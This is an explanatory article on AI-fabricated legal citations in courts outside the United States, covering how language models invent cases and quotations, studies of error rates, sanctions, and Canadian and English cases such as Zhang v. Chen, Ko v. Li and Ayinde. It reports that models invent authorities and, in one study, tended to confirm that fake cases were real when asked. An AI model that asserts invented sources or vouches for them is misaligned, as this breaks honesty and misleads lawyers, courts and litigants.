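# AI-fabricated legal citations in courts outside the United States

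## How invented cases reach a court, and what a court can do about them

An AI-fabricated legal citation is a reference in a court document to a judgment, or a quotation from a judgment, invented by a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). Since 2023, lawyers and self-represented litigants in dozens of countries have put such citations before judges. The case that made the problem known was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records that in June 2023 a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing with at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. About two thirds of the decisions in the database come from the United States, and several hundred come from other countries, including Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia.

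Invented cases cause harm because much of the law in common-law systems, which descend from England's, comes from past judgments. A higher court's ruling on a point binds the courts below it, while a ruling from another country or from a court of equal rank is usually only persuasive. A party who wants the judge to accept a legal proposition therefore has to cite an authority for it, meaning a past judgment or a statute. The judge uses the citation to find that authority. Many courts now give each judgment a neutral citation, such as [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), which anyone can use to look it up.

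Judges do not have time to look up every authority, so they rely on the people who appear before them to cite real ones. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice judges repeated a colleague's remark that the administration of justice depends on courts being able to rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before them. If nobody catches a false authority, it can end up in a judgment that later courts follow. National Magazine, a Canadian legal periodical, describes a Quebec Superior Court decision whose reasons appear to cite fictitious cases, though nobody has established that AI was responsible.

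### How a language model makes up a case

Plausible but false output is usually called hallucination. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains where it comes from. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution it learned from a vast body of writing. This basic procedure does not involve checking a law report.

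Legal citations are easy for a language model to fabricate because their form is so regular. A model asked for an English judgment on homelessness is likely to produce "R (on the application of", then a surname, "v", the name of a London borough, a year in square brackets, the letters EWHC and a number of up to four digits. Each piece is probable given the pieces before it, but no step checks whether the whole citation matches a real judgment. The model generates the case summary in the same way, so the summary tends to say what the user was looking for. Asking the model whether the case was real was a poor safeguard in 2023, because the models that Dahl and colleagues tested tended to answer yes about any case, including fake ones.

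Those researchers asked four models of that period more than 800,000 questions about American federal cases. On direct, checkable questions, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion, the error rate ranged from 58 per cent for ChatGPT 4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2. A British Columbia judge cited the study in *Zhang v. Chen*, Canada's first known case of a lawyer filing invented authorities. The figures are now out of date, and they do not measure how often a model invents a case while drafting, because they also count errors such as a wrong judge's name.

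Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. Around 25 per cent of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent with the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If the errors were independent, a document with ten citations from GPT-5.1 would have about an even chance of containing at least one false citation.

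GPT-5.1 is a year old, and newer tests suggest that the best systems are inventing fewer citations outright. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, the best models almost never cited a statutory section that does not exist, even from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models were at or near zero, but some small models that seldom used the tool still invented around a fifth of the sections they cited. Statutes are probably an easier test than precedents. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found hallucinations in 66.9 per cent of the models' references to precedents and 14.8 per cent of their references to statutes.

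A model that rarely invents sources can still misuse real ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 5,140 citations by 15 models. Only 1.6 per cent pointed to a legal provision that does not exist, but 45.2 per cent pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 got 90.3 per cent of its citations right, while the weakest model got 23.1 per cent right.

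AI products made for lawyers also hallucinate. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering and found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent, counting misstatements of law as well as invented cases. UNC Law Library cites their 2025 article in *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In Canada's Federal Court, a lawyer used Visto.ai, a product designed for immigration practitioners. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, the judge found that the tool had invented two cases and cited a real one for a proposition it did not support. This came to light only because the court could not locate several authorities and repeatedly directed the lawyer to supply them.

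Invented cases can come from AI answers in search results, even when the person citing them never opens a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026, and that the Guardian understood it came from an AI answer in an internet search. Charlotin lists an earlier High Court case, *Choksi v IPS*, in which a lawyer's two fabricated cases came from Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

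### Four kinds of false authority

The simplest kind of invented case does not exist under any name or number. A search in a legal database usually exposes it. Some countries have free databases, such as the National Archives in England and Wales and CanLII, a non-profit service with judgments from all Canadian courts. In a decision quoted by Liu and colleagues, an Ontario tribunal remarked that checking needs only "a simple search on CanLII". Databases have gaps, so a missing result does not quite prove that a case was invented. When Liu and colleagues tested the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on American citations, it wrongly flagged 65.9 per cent of the genuine citations that were missing from a free database.

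Sometimes an invented case carries a real case's citation number. The lawyers in *Ayinde* relied on a homelessness case called *El Gendi*, [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). No such case exists, and the number belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. To catch a fake like this, a reader has to compare the case names as well as check that the number belongs to a real case.

A fabricated authority, in the strict sense, is either a case that does not exist or a quotation that its supposed source does not contain. An invented quotation attributed to a real case is harder to catch, because the case's name and number are both correct. Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, describes one that would have passed a check against a legal database. To find the error, someone must open the judgment and search for the quoted words.

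The remaining problem is a real case cited for a point it does not support. Searching for a name, number or phrase will not reveal it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends reading the cited case carefully, and there are few other ways to check. This kind of error is the hardest to spot. It is also the hardest to condemn, because competent lawyers disagree about what a judgment stands for.

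Software can do part of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents with search tools look for them. GPT-5 found 95.2 per cent of the altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of the misrepresented holdings, but about six in ten of all its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code agent, found 62.8 per cent of the errors, and 76.1 per cent of its flags were correct. Either system could help a clerk decide where to look first, but a lawyer would still need to read the cases before signing a filing.

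### What a court can order

Courts have dealt with invented citations under their existing powers. The mildest response is to name the fault in a published judgment, where clients and colleagues can read it. Often the court does nothing more. Law360 Canada found 177 Canadian decisions on AI misuse between February 2024 and June 2026, and in 60 of them the court or tribunal identified the problem but imposed no consequence.

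The next step up is a costs order, which makes one side or its lawyer pay for the work that the false material caused. A court can also strike out a document or a whole claim, which ends the argument without a decision on its merits. It can refer the lawyer to the regulator, which has the power to discipline or suspend them. Contempt of court is more serious. It means interference with the administration of justice and can bring a fine or prison. The most serious step is to send the papers to the police. The judges in *Ayinde* list much the same range for England and Wales.

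The most severe sanctions are hard to impose because they depend on what the person knew. In English law, contempt requires that the person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so negligence is not enough. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot and checked nothing was careless, perhaps grossly so, but may have believed the material was true. Most cases therefore tend to lead to costs orders or referral to the regulator.

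Costs orders can serve two purposes, and much of the argument in the cases depends on which one the judge has in mind. One is compensation, which is based on the other side's loss. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group* (2025), a firm had filed false, AI-generated citations to documents, and the judge ordered its solicitors to pay personally what their use of AI had cost the other parties. Wasted costs orders in England and Wales work on the same principle. The lawyer must have acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, and the conduct must have caused a party unnecessary expense. The lawyer may therefore owe very little if an opponent spots the fake quickly, even if the conduct was serious.

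British Columbia courts reserve special costs, a punitive award, for reprehensible conduct or abuse of process. A lawyer who made an honest mistake may therefore avoid special costs but still have to pay for the trouble the mistake caused.

Part of this scheme does not apply to self-represented litigants, because a lawyer's duties come with the licence to practise. English barristers must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court, and English solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. Someone arguing their own case has no such professional duties and no regulator to be referred to. In May 2023 the Court of Appeal of Western Australia found that authorities cited by a Mr Nash, who represented himself, were fictitious. It dismissed his appeal and imposed no penalty, according to Charlotin's entry.

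Self-represented litigants can still face consequences for citing invented cases. A court can order them to pay costs, reject their documents or hold them in contempt for deliberate deception, and a sound claim may fail because they supported it with fake law. *Another judge rails against GenAI use* (Kanapathippillai, 2025) reports an Australian judge's view that self-represented litigants must do their homework too, after one of them filled an application to annul his bankruptcy with fake citations. That expectation is fairer where people can search judgments for free, as they can in Canada.

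### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started his database of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. The following month it held 116 cases from 12 countries (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*), and by 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). According to Vaquill, a legal data company, 1,492 of 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026 came from the United States and 692 from elsewhere.

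An early tally in Law360 Canada counted 17 cases from Australia, 13 from Canada and nine from the United Kingdom in the database. *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* (Mach, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the database held at least 150 Canadian decisions later than *Zhang v. Chen*. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls knowing of only two or three in February 2025. A team at the University of New South Wales reviewed more than 520 cases from ten jurisdictions up to September 2025 and found Australia second only to the United States, according to LawFuel's *Courts Drowning in Fake AI Cases as New Report Sounds Alarm*.

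Most of the people in these cases had no lawyer. Lee finds that 64 per cent of the British entries involve people without a lawyer and 18 per cent involve lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. For Canada, BriefGlance's *AI's Phantom Cases* (2026) attributes 78.4 per cent of fake citations to self-represented litigants. Worldwide, Hicks counts more than 800 cases that involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill counted 587 such cases in the United States a few weeks earlier, so perhaps 200 come from other countries, where they make up a little under a third of all cases. These figures do not show that lawyers are more careful. In Australia's Federal Circuit Court, 79 per cent of migration litigants had no lawyer in 2023–24, according to Switzer, so most fake citations from such a court will come from people without one.

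The number of cases may have peaked. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools, and says of the phenomenon overall, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The decline is consistent with newer tests of how often AI tools invent cases. But the counts could also fall if errors were shifting from invented cases to misused real ones, which courts notice less often.

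All these totals depend on what a court noticed and chose to write down. They miss fakes that nobody caught and those that a lawyer withdrew before any ruling. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so it probably understates the foreign share. The counts also use different definitions. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for 2026 alone and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Nobody knows how many filings people now prepare with AI, so none of these counts can be converted into an error rate.

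## Canada: Zhang v. Chen and the lawyer in Ko v. Li

*Zhang v. Chen* began as a dispute between parents over parenting time with their three children, according to Thompson Rivers University's *TRU alum wins landmark AI case* (2024). The children lived near Vancouver with their mother, Ms. Zhang. Their father, Mr. Chen, lived in China and wanted them to visit him there, but Zhang opposed the trip. In December 2023 Chen's lawyer, Chong Ke, applied to the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court, for an order allowing it. The application relied on only two cases, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *Cautionary Tales of Using AI Chatbots*, and ChatGPT had made up both.

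Global News' *Court hits B.C. lawyer with costs over fake AI-generated cases* (2024) quotes the invented summaries. In *M.M. v. A.M.*, 2019 BCSC 2060, a judge supposedly let a mother take her seven-year-old to India for six weeks. In *B.S. v. S.S.*, 2017 BCSC 2162, another mother supposedly got permission to take her nine-year-old to China for four weeks. In both summaries the father had agreed to the trip in writing, so it is odd that a judge had to rule on it, and neither case would have helped much against a parent who objected. That casts doubt on the claim in *B.C. lawyer reprimanded for citing fake cases invented by ChatGPT* (Proctor, 2024) that real cases like these would have been compelling precedents.

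Zhang's lawyers could not find the two cases and asked Ke for copies. Ke withdrew the cases when she realised they were fake, but did not tell the other side why. She later admitted by email that they were fake and apologised. She never argued them in court. The application went ahead without them and failed, at least for the time being. Lang (2024), in *ChatGPT foils counsel’s application, resulting in costs award and law society investigation*, reports that the court put off the question of travel until a parenting report was ready. In the meantime Chen got video calls, and time with the children in British Columbia on the terms Zhang had proposed.

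Zhang also wanted Ke to pay ordinary costs and punitive special costs personally. In February 2024 Justice David Masuhara refused special costs but ordered Ke to pay the ordinary costs of the application herself. Global News describes the amount as the equivalent of two full days of hearing time, potentially several thousand dollars. Ke also had to review all her files that were before the court. She had to tell the opposing lawyers immediately if she found AI-generated material in any of them, or report within 30 days that she had found none.

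The Law Society of British Columbia, which regulates the province's lawyers, was investigating Ke when the judgment came out. *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence* (Thiele, 2026) describes an Ontario decision from July 2026 as Canada's first to discipline a lawyer for misusing AI before a court, so the investigation of Ke had probably not led to a published penalty by then.

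### An abuse of process without special costs

Masuhara's reasons seem contradictory. He wrote that citing fake cases in court filings "is an abuse of process and is tantamount to making a false statement". Abuse of process is one of the two grounds for special costs, yet he refused to award them.

He refused special costs because Ke had been naive about ChatGPT and had not meant to deceive anyone, her apology was sincere, and she had already suffered from bad publicity. According to Law360 Canada's *Generative AI still no substitute for professional expertise B.C. judge says* (2024), he regarded special costs against a lawyer as an "extraordinary step" that a mistake, or even negligence, does not justify. He also saw no chance that the fakes would have gone undetected, because Zhang had a well-resourced legal team. McCarthy Tétrault's *Landmark Decision about Hallucinated Legal Authorities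 in BC Signals Caution* (2024) adds that the lawyers would have had to produce copies of their authorities before the hearing, which would have exposed the fakes.

The withdrawal resolves only part of the contradiction. Masuhara's warning covers court filings "and other materials handed up to the court". Ke never handed the cases up, but she filed an application that contained them, so on a natural reading the warning covers her too, although withdrawing the cases made the abuse less serious.

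Ke's lack of intent is a better explanation, provided that "abuse of process" has two meanings here. In the warning, it describes the act of filing a fake case, which misuses the court's procedure whatever the lawyer believed. In the test for special costs, it also involves a degree of fault, which Global News paraphrases as serious abuse of the judicial system, or deliberately dishonest or malicious misconduct. Ke committed the act without that degree of fault, so the refusal to award special costs is consistent with the warning. But this reading makes the warning weaker than it sounds, since most lawyers who trust a chatbot honestly believe that its cases are real.

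That defence should get harder to use. Masuhara found that Ke had overlooked warnings from the Law Society in 2023 and the warning on ChatGPT itself. A judge could more easily call the same mistake reckless today, because lawyers have had years of publicity to learn from.

The point about Zhang's legal team is the least convincing. If special costs punish conduct, the other side's resources should not matter much. A mother without a lawyer might never have discovered the fakes, but Ke's conduct would have been the same. The award of ordinary costs is easier to defend because it did not depend on bad faith and compensated Zhang for extra work that Ke had caused, partly by taking so long to explain herself.

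### Ko v. Li: four cases, three of them invented

In May 2025 an Ontario judge dealt with a lawyer who, unlike Ke, had relied on fabricated cases in oral argument. Jisuh Lee, a Toronto sole practitioner, represented Hanna Ko in a family case that became an estate case when Ko's husband died. Ko wanted the court to set aside a divorce order and remove an estate trustee. Lee's factum, the written argument for the motion, cited four cases with links to CanLII. Sookman (2025), in *AI Hallucinations Lawyers*, reproduces Justice Frederick Myers's account of what he found when he looked them up.

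| Case in the factum | What Myers found |
|---|---|
| *Alam v. Shah*, 2023 ONSC 1772 | The link opened a different case, about commercial real estate |
| *DaCosta v. DaCosta*, 2010 ONSC 2178 | The link led to an error page |
| *Meschino Estate v. Meschino*, 1998 CanLII 14734 | The link opened a different case, about wrongful dismissal |
| *Johnson v. Lanka*, 2010 ONSC 4124 | A real case, but the judge in it had refused to remove the trustees, while the factum claimed the opposite |

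Myers tried the first two links during the hearing and asked Lee whether AI had prepared the factum. She replied that her office did not usually work that way and that she would have to check with her clerk. She could not give him copies of the cases. Afterwards he searched two commercial databases and Google for the three missing cases and found nothing.

A few days later, in 2025 ONSC 2766, he issued a show-cause order requiring Lee to come to court and explain why he should not cite her for contempt. He added that he did not yet know all the facts and that she was presumed innocent.

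The decision lists the duties that a lawyer may breach with a factum like this one. Lawyers must represent the law faithfully and must not fabricate cases or cite real ones for points they do not support. They must be competent in research and technology, supervise their staff, and make sure a human reviews anything AI produces. They must read cases before citing them. Myers called not misleading the court a litigation lawyer's most fundamental duty. Only the duty of human review is specific to AI, and it closely resembles the duty to supervise staff.

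Myers contrasted Lee with Ke, who he said had caught her own mistake before the hearing, apologised and withdrawn her document. This is generous to Ke, since Zhang's lawyers were the first to raise the problem. But the main difference still holds, because Lee had relied on two of the suspect cases in oral argument and had not corrected anything days later.

### Why the first contempt proceeding ended

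Lee then wrote to the court that her staff had prepared the factum partly with ChatGPT. She apologised, withdrew the factum and promised at least six hours of training in legal ethics and technology. In 2025 ONSC 2965, which Sookman (2025) quotes at length in a second post, Myers ended the proceeding on the conditions that Lee complete the training and not bill Ko for the research, the factum or the hearing.

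He reasoned that a contempt hearing is meant to denounce misconduct and deter other lawyers, and that press coverage had already done both. A hearing was likely to add a small fine at most. He compared this with the United States, where judges have typically fined lawyers about US$5,000 for fake citations, but where they have a different role in regulating lawyers and can impose sanctions far more readily. He was also sympathetic, writing that somebody had to be the first lawyer in Ontario to submit fake citations and that it was likely to be someone very junior or very senior.

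Myers faulted Lee for signing and using the factum without checking it, not for using ChatGPT or delegating the draft. He thought it hardly mattered whether AI, a clerk or a student had written it, because the lawyer who relies on a document is responsible for it. He left questions of staff supervision and technological competence to the Law Society of Ontario.

### The student who did not exist

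Lee had falsely told the court that a student drafted the factum. She had written it herself with ChatGPT, and had not employed a law student since the summer of 2024 or an associate since 2020.

The Law Society's investigator uncovered this by asking Lee to name the person responsible. Thiele recounts that Lee refused until the investigator reminded her that she could not legally do so, and then admitted that the person did not exist. On 30 September 2025 she also confessed to the court in an unsolicited letter. Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court* quotes her explanation that she had lied out of fear and "sheer embarrassment".

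By Myers's reasoning, the lie gave her no defence, because she was responsible for the factum no matter who had drafted it. But it made her look candid, which was one of the reasons he had let the matter go. He now ordered her to show cause again, this time for deceiving the court during the first contempt proceeding, and referred the prosecution to Ontario's attorney general.

At a conference in December 2025, Lee appeared without a lawyer and asked to settle the matter by confessing and apologising again, but Myers refused. Escott (2025) notes in *From hallucination to indictment* that criminal contempt can bring up to five years in prison, and that Myers insisted on a fair trial even for someone determined to admit guilt. WeirFoulds' *The Saga of Ko v. Li* (2025) quotes Myers calling his position a "procedural quandary". In the resulting decision, 2025 ONSC 6785, he appointed a criminal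 defence lawyer to advise the court on how to proceed fairly.

The Crown, as prosecutor, argued that Lee had already committed criminal contempt by filing the factum, because failing to check her citations showed "indifference akin to recklessness", and that her lies then made it worse. If a court accepted the first claim, a lawyer in Ontario could commit a crime by carelessly trusting a chatbot, which is a lower bar than the English requirement of knowledge or no honest belief. The case may not settle the point, because the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Ko v. Li* (2026), a short procedural decision from January, describes the charge as concerning only the untruthful statements. Myers also renamed the proceeding *His Majesty the King v. Jisuh Lee* to reflect its criminal nature. The case was still open in late July 2026, with a hearing expected later in the year.

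### Six months' suspension

The regulator's case ended first. On 16 July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal, which hears misconduct cases against Ontario lawyers, suspended Lee for six months starting the next day and ordered her to pay the Law Society C$10,000. Law Times' *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied* cites two specialists who believe this is the first time a Canadian regulator has suspended a lawyer over AI misuse.

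The six months in *Law Society of Ontario v. Lee*, 2026 ONLSTH 136, should not be treated as the standard penalty for fake citations, because the tribunal also found that the lawyer had knowingly deceived the court three times in about two weeks. It accepted that using AI to help prepare submissions is not misconduct in itself. Law Times' *‘Out of character’* (2026) quotes the tribunal as "concerned" about her reckless reliance on invented cases but "extremely troubled" by her repeated lies to the court and the Law Society.

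She also had a good deal in her favour, including a clean record over 30 years and almost no experience with ChatGPT. She had taken Ko on through legal aid after a referral from a women's charity, and had kept working for her when the funding stopped. The two sides had jointly proposed the six months, so the tribunal asked whether accepting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute, which is an easier test to pass than whether six months was the best penalty. The lawyers found no earlier Ontario penalty decision on hallucinated material to compare it with.

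### Real cases, invented quotations

Myers soon met a subtler version of the problem in *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), an Ontario Superior Court of Justice case. He examined a factum by Khalid Parvaiz, a sole practitioner who had joined the bar in 2022. Every case in the disputed passages was real and had a correct neutral citation, but seven paragraphs contained quotations that do not appear in those cases. Parvaiz attributed one, on arbitration, to a leading Supreme Court of Canada judgment. He attributed two others to the wrong judge. None of the citations had paragraph numbers, which lawyers normally give so that readers can find the quoted words.

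Parvaiz admitted that five of the paragraphs were inaccurate and blamed carelessness and misreading. He denied using AI. Myers could not see how anyone could misread a case and produce a polished quotation that helped their argument, let alone do it seven times. He reasoned that Parvaiz had either used AI and was being untruthful, or had made up the quotations himself.

Myers thought AI was the most obvious explanation but made no finding. His caution is understandable, because in *Ko v. Li* he had accepted a lawyer's account that turned out to be false. He wrote that a judge in a show-cause proceeding cannot inspect computer metadata or cross-examine the lawyer, and he sent the decision to the Law Society, which can investigate. The other side had also sought costs from Parvaiz personally, but dropped that claim when his clients agreed to pay C$32,747.40 for the failed motion. Myers could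 not tell whether Parvaiz had contributed any of that money.

### The largest costs order, and people without lawyers

In June 2026 the Law Society Tribunal ordered Shahryar Mazaheri, a suspended lawyer representing himself, to pay the Law Society C$31,150 in costs. He had used AI to prepare two factums and two affidavits in an attempt to lift his suspension and exclude evidence, and had not checked the output. Some of the cases cited did not exist, and others were irrelevant. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes Tom Macintosh Zheng, a lawyer who tracks such decisions, as saying that the previous Canadian record was C$17,550, in an Alberta appeal.

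The size of the order in *Mazaheri v. Law Society of Ontario*, 2026 ONLSTH 112, only partly reflects the AI misuse. The order covers the cost of motions that the Law Society had to fight in any case, and the tribunal treated the misuse as an additional, "significantly aggravating" factor.

Zheng counted seven Canadian decisions on AI hallucinations or misuse in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in roughly the first half of 2026. About 81 per cent involved people representing themselves. In *Geismayr*, 2025 BCCRT 217, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, self-represented owners cited ten cases, nine of which did not exist.

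Self-represented litigants sometimes know that the citations they file are fake. In August 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife C$1,000 after he cited four invented decisions, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000 over use of fake AI-generated* (2026), a lawyer had already told him that the decisions did not exist, but he filed his arguments without removing them. He probably paid less than Ke did, although his conduct was worse.

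### Whether to declare the use of AI

Some Canadian courts have tried to prevent these problems by making people declare their use of AI. The Federal Court, which hears immigration and other federal cases, requires a standard statement that AI "was used to generate content in this document", but the statement does not have to explain how.

The Canadian Bar Association objected to the proposal in November 2023. It argued that disclosure could endanger solicitor-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. A lawyer's prompts, for example, might contain what the client said or show which arguments the lawyer was considering. The association also thought a declaration was unnecessary because lawyers already have a professional duty to file accurate material.

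The Federal Court answered the second point by arguing that self-represented litigants have no such professional duties, so a rule for them alone would unfairly burden the people with the least help while lawyers relied on their existing obligations. As for privilege, a one-line statement reveals very little. The privilege objection is stronger against courts that ask how a person used AI. McCarthy Tétrault lists the Yukon Supreme Court, Manitoba's Court of King's Bench and Nova Scotia's Provincial Court as having such rules in March 2024. At that time, Alberta's courts urged caution and human checking without requiring disclosure, and British Columbia's had no official guidance. Masuhara had told Ke only that it would be "prudent" to disclose AI content in future.

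Canada still has no single rule, and Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026) reports that courts were developing new policies in June 2026. Ontario's civil courts have had a different kind of requirement since 2024. Under Rule 4.06.1(2.1), a factum must include a signed statement that the signer is satisfied that every authority in it is authentic. The rule applies whether or not the lawyer used AI, so the privilege objection hardly arises. But it mentions only a party's lawyer, which is the imbalance the Federal Court wanted to avoid.

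The Ontario approach seems better suited to the cases above. A declaration depends on people admitting that they used AI, and both Lee and Parvaiz denied it when Myers asked. Ontario's certificate makes the lawyer vouch for the citations. Still, both lawyers left it out of their factums, and nobody stopped them from filing. The certificate also covers the authenticity of the authorities but does not mention quotations, so a lawyer who had confirmed that each of Parvaiz's cases existed could have signed it honestly without noticing that the quotations were fake.

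## England and Wales: Ayinde, Al-Haroun and their consequences

The leading English case, *Ayinde*, arose from a claim for housing by Frederick Ayinde, who had chronic kidney disease and had been sleeping on park benches. In August 2024 a county court judge quashed the London Borough of Haringey's refusal to treat him as a priority for housing, but the council still did not house him. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, then applied on his behalf for judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of a public body's decision. In England a solicitor usually runs a case and hires a barrister to draft the arguments and speak in court. Ayinde's solicitor was Victor Amadigwe, the charity's chief executive, and his barrister was Sarah Forey, who was still in pupillage, the practical stage of a barrister's training.

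Forey's written grounds misstated the law. Section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 says that a council "may" house someone while it reviews a decision about their homelessness, but Forey wrote that it must. She cited *El Gendi*, the invented case whose citation number belongs to a dispute about business rates, and said the High Court had held in it that failing to house someone during a review was a breach of statutory duty. That holding would be hard to reconcile with the word "may", so anyone who had read the section had a reason to look the case up. Four other cases she cited did not exist, including one supposedly from the Court of Appeal.

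On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor asked for copies of the five cases, and two weeks later wrote again to say that they did not exist. Forey drafted a reply calling the problem "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain it. Amadigwe approved it after asking only for "me" and "I" to be changed to "we", and a paralegal sent it.

By the time Mr Justice Ritchie heard the case in the High Court in April 2025, the council had housed Ayinde and only costs were in dispute. The council had ignored so many deadlines that Ritchie barred it from defending the claim and ordered it to pay £13,500 towards Ayinde's costs. The council had also applied for a wasted costs order against Ayinde's lawyers. A court can make such an order only if the lawyers were at fault, their conduct caused unnecessary expense, and the order is just in all the circumstances. The council's own defaults counted against making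 the order, but Ritchie thought the lawyers' "appalling professional misbehaviour" outweighed those defaults.

Forey told the judge that she kept copies of cases in a box, along with a list of what each had decided, and had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into her document. He rejected this explanation because the case did not exist, so she could not have had a copy of it. He did not find that she had used AI, since she had not given sworn evidence or been cross-examined. He did not need to decide the point, because citing fake cases was improper and unreasonable wherever they came from.

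Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He also cut the council's £13,500 bill by £7,000, partly because he would not allow the full price of a document containing fake citations. The cut was larger than the wasted costs order, and he did not tie it to any loss by the council. It included £5,000 of the solicitors' fees, which he disallowed, saying their conduct "should be marked" in this way. An English judge can therefore penalise lawyers by disallowing fees, even though wasted costs orders are meant to compensate.

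### The duty to check

Ritchie's order referred the case under the Hamid jurisdiction, the High Court's power to call lawyers before it and enforce their duties to the court. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson heard it together with *Al-Haroun*, a commercial case with a similar problem. They gave judgment on 6 June 2025.

The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court, such as the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research, just as lawyers are responsible for a trainee's work. Justice Myers had taken much the same view in Ontario a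 few weeks earlier. The English judges went further by requiring heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure that their lawyers comply. Judges at future Hamid hearings will ask whether they have done so.

How a court responds to false citations depends on the facts. The judges listed the need to enforce standards, how the false material got into the case, whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation, and what the lawyer did to limit the damage. A court should also consider the time and money others spent, the effect on the litigation and what is proportionate. A lawyer can still influence some of these factors after an opponent spots the fake by explaining fully and truthfully what happened, which the "cosmetic errors" letter failed to do.

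Lawyers at the hearing argued that public criticism was a severe punishment and reduced the need for further action. Myers had accepted a similar argument when he ended the first contempt proceeding against Lee. Sharp and Johnson accepted that public criticism hurts, but held that it will rarely be enough on its own, because fake material poses too great a risk to the administration of justice. They expect courts to refer the lawyer to the regulator in most cases.

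### Was Forey in contempt?

Whether Forey was in contempt depended on what she knew or honestly believed about her citations. The judges saw two possible explanations for the fake cases. She might have included them deliberately, which would clearly be contempt, or she might have used AI and lied by denying it in a signed witness statement, which would also be contempt. The judges therefore found that the threshold for starting contempt proceedings was met.

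The argument leaves out a possibility that Forey had raised in a second witness statement, filed the evening before the hearing. She wrote that she might have searched Google or Safari and taken account of AI-generated summaries without realising what they were. If so, she neither planted the fakes nor lied about using AI. The judges said they had no evidence that the five cases came from such a summary, and that her barrister had not directly argued that they did. Her solicitors had searched the internet and found the citations only in Ritchie's judgment and in reports about it.

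That search proves little, because an AI summary may change the next time someone asks. For example, in the Upper Tribunal case *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration adviser had cited an invented case called *Horleston*. His best guess was that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident. When the tribunal's judges put the same question to Google's AI in slightly different ways, it named different panels of Court of Appeal judges who had supposedly decided the case. All the judges it named had been sitting in that court at the time.

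Still, the innocent explanation fits Forey's case badly. She said that her list of cases came from particular websites, but nobody suggested that the fakes had appeared on them. She deleted the list after Ritchie's hearing and said a senior colleague had advised her to. She had also drafted documents with non-existent cases for another client of the law centre. An unnoticed summary could easily explain one fake citation, but is less likely to explain two batches of them.

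The gap in the argument would have mattered more at a trial, where a judge would have had to be sure of her guilt. At this stage the question was only whether she might have committed contempt. Even the innocent explanation might not have cleared her, because Ritchie had found that she cited the cases "not caring whether they existed or not", which is close to having no honest belief in them.

The judges nevertheless decided not to start contempt proceedings, which they considered a poor way to settle complicated facts. A case against Forey alone also could not examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. (Her chambers disputed her claim that she had received too little supervision.) She was very junior, was apparently working beyond her competence, and already faced public criticism and an investigation by her regulator. The judges said that their main concern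 was to make lawyers understand the consequences of unchecked AI research, and that their decision was not a precedent.

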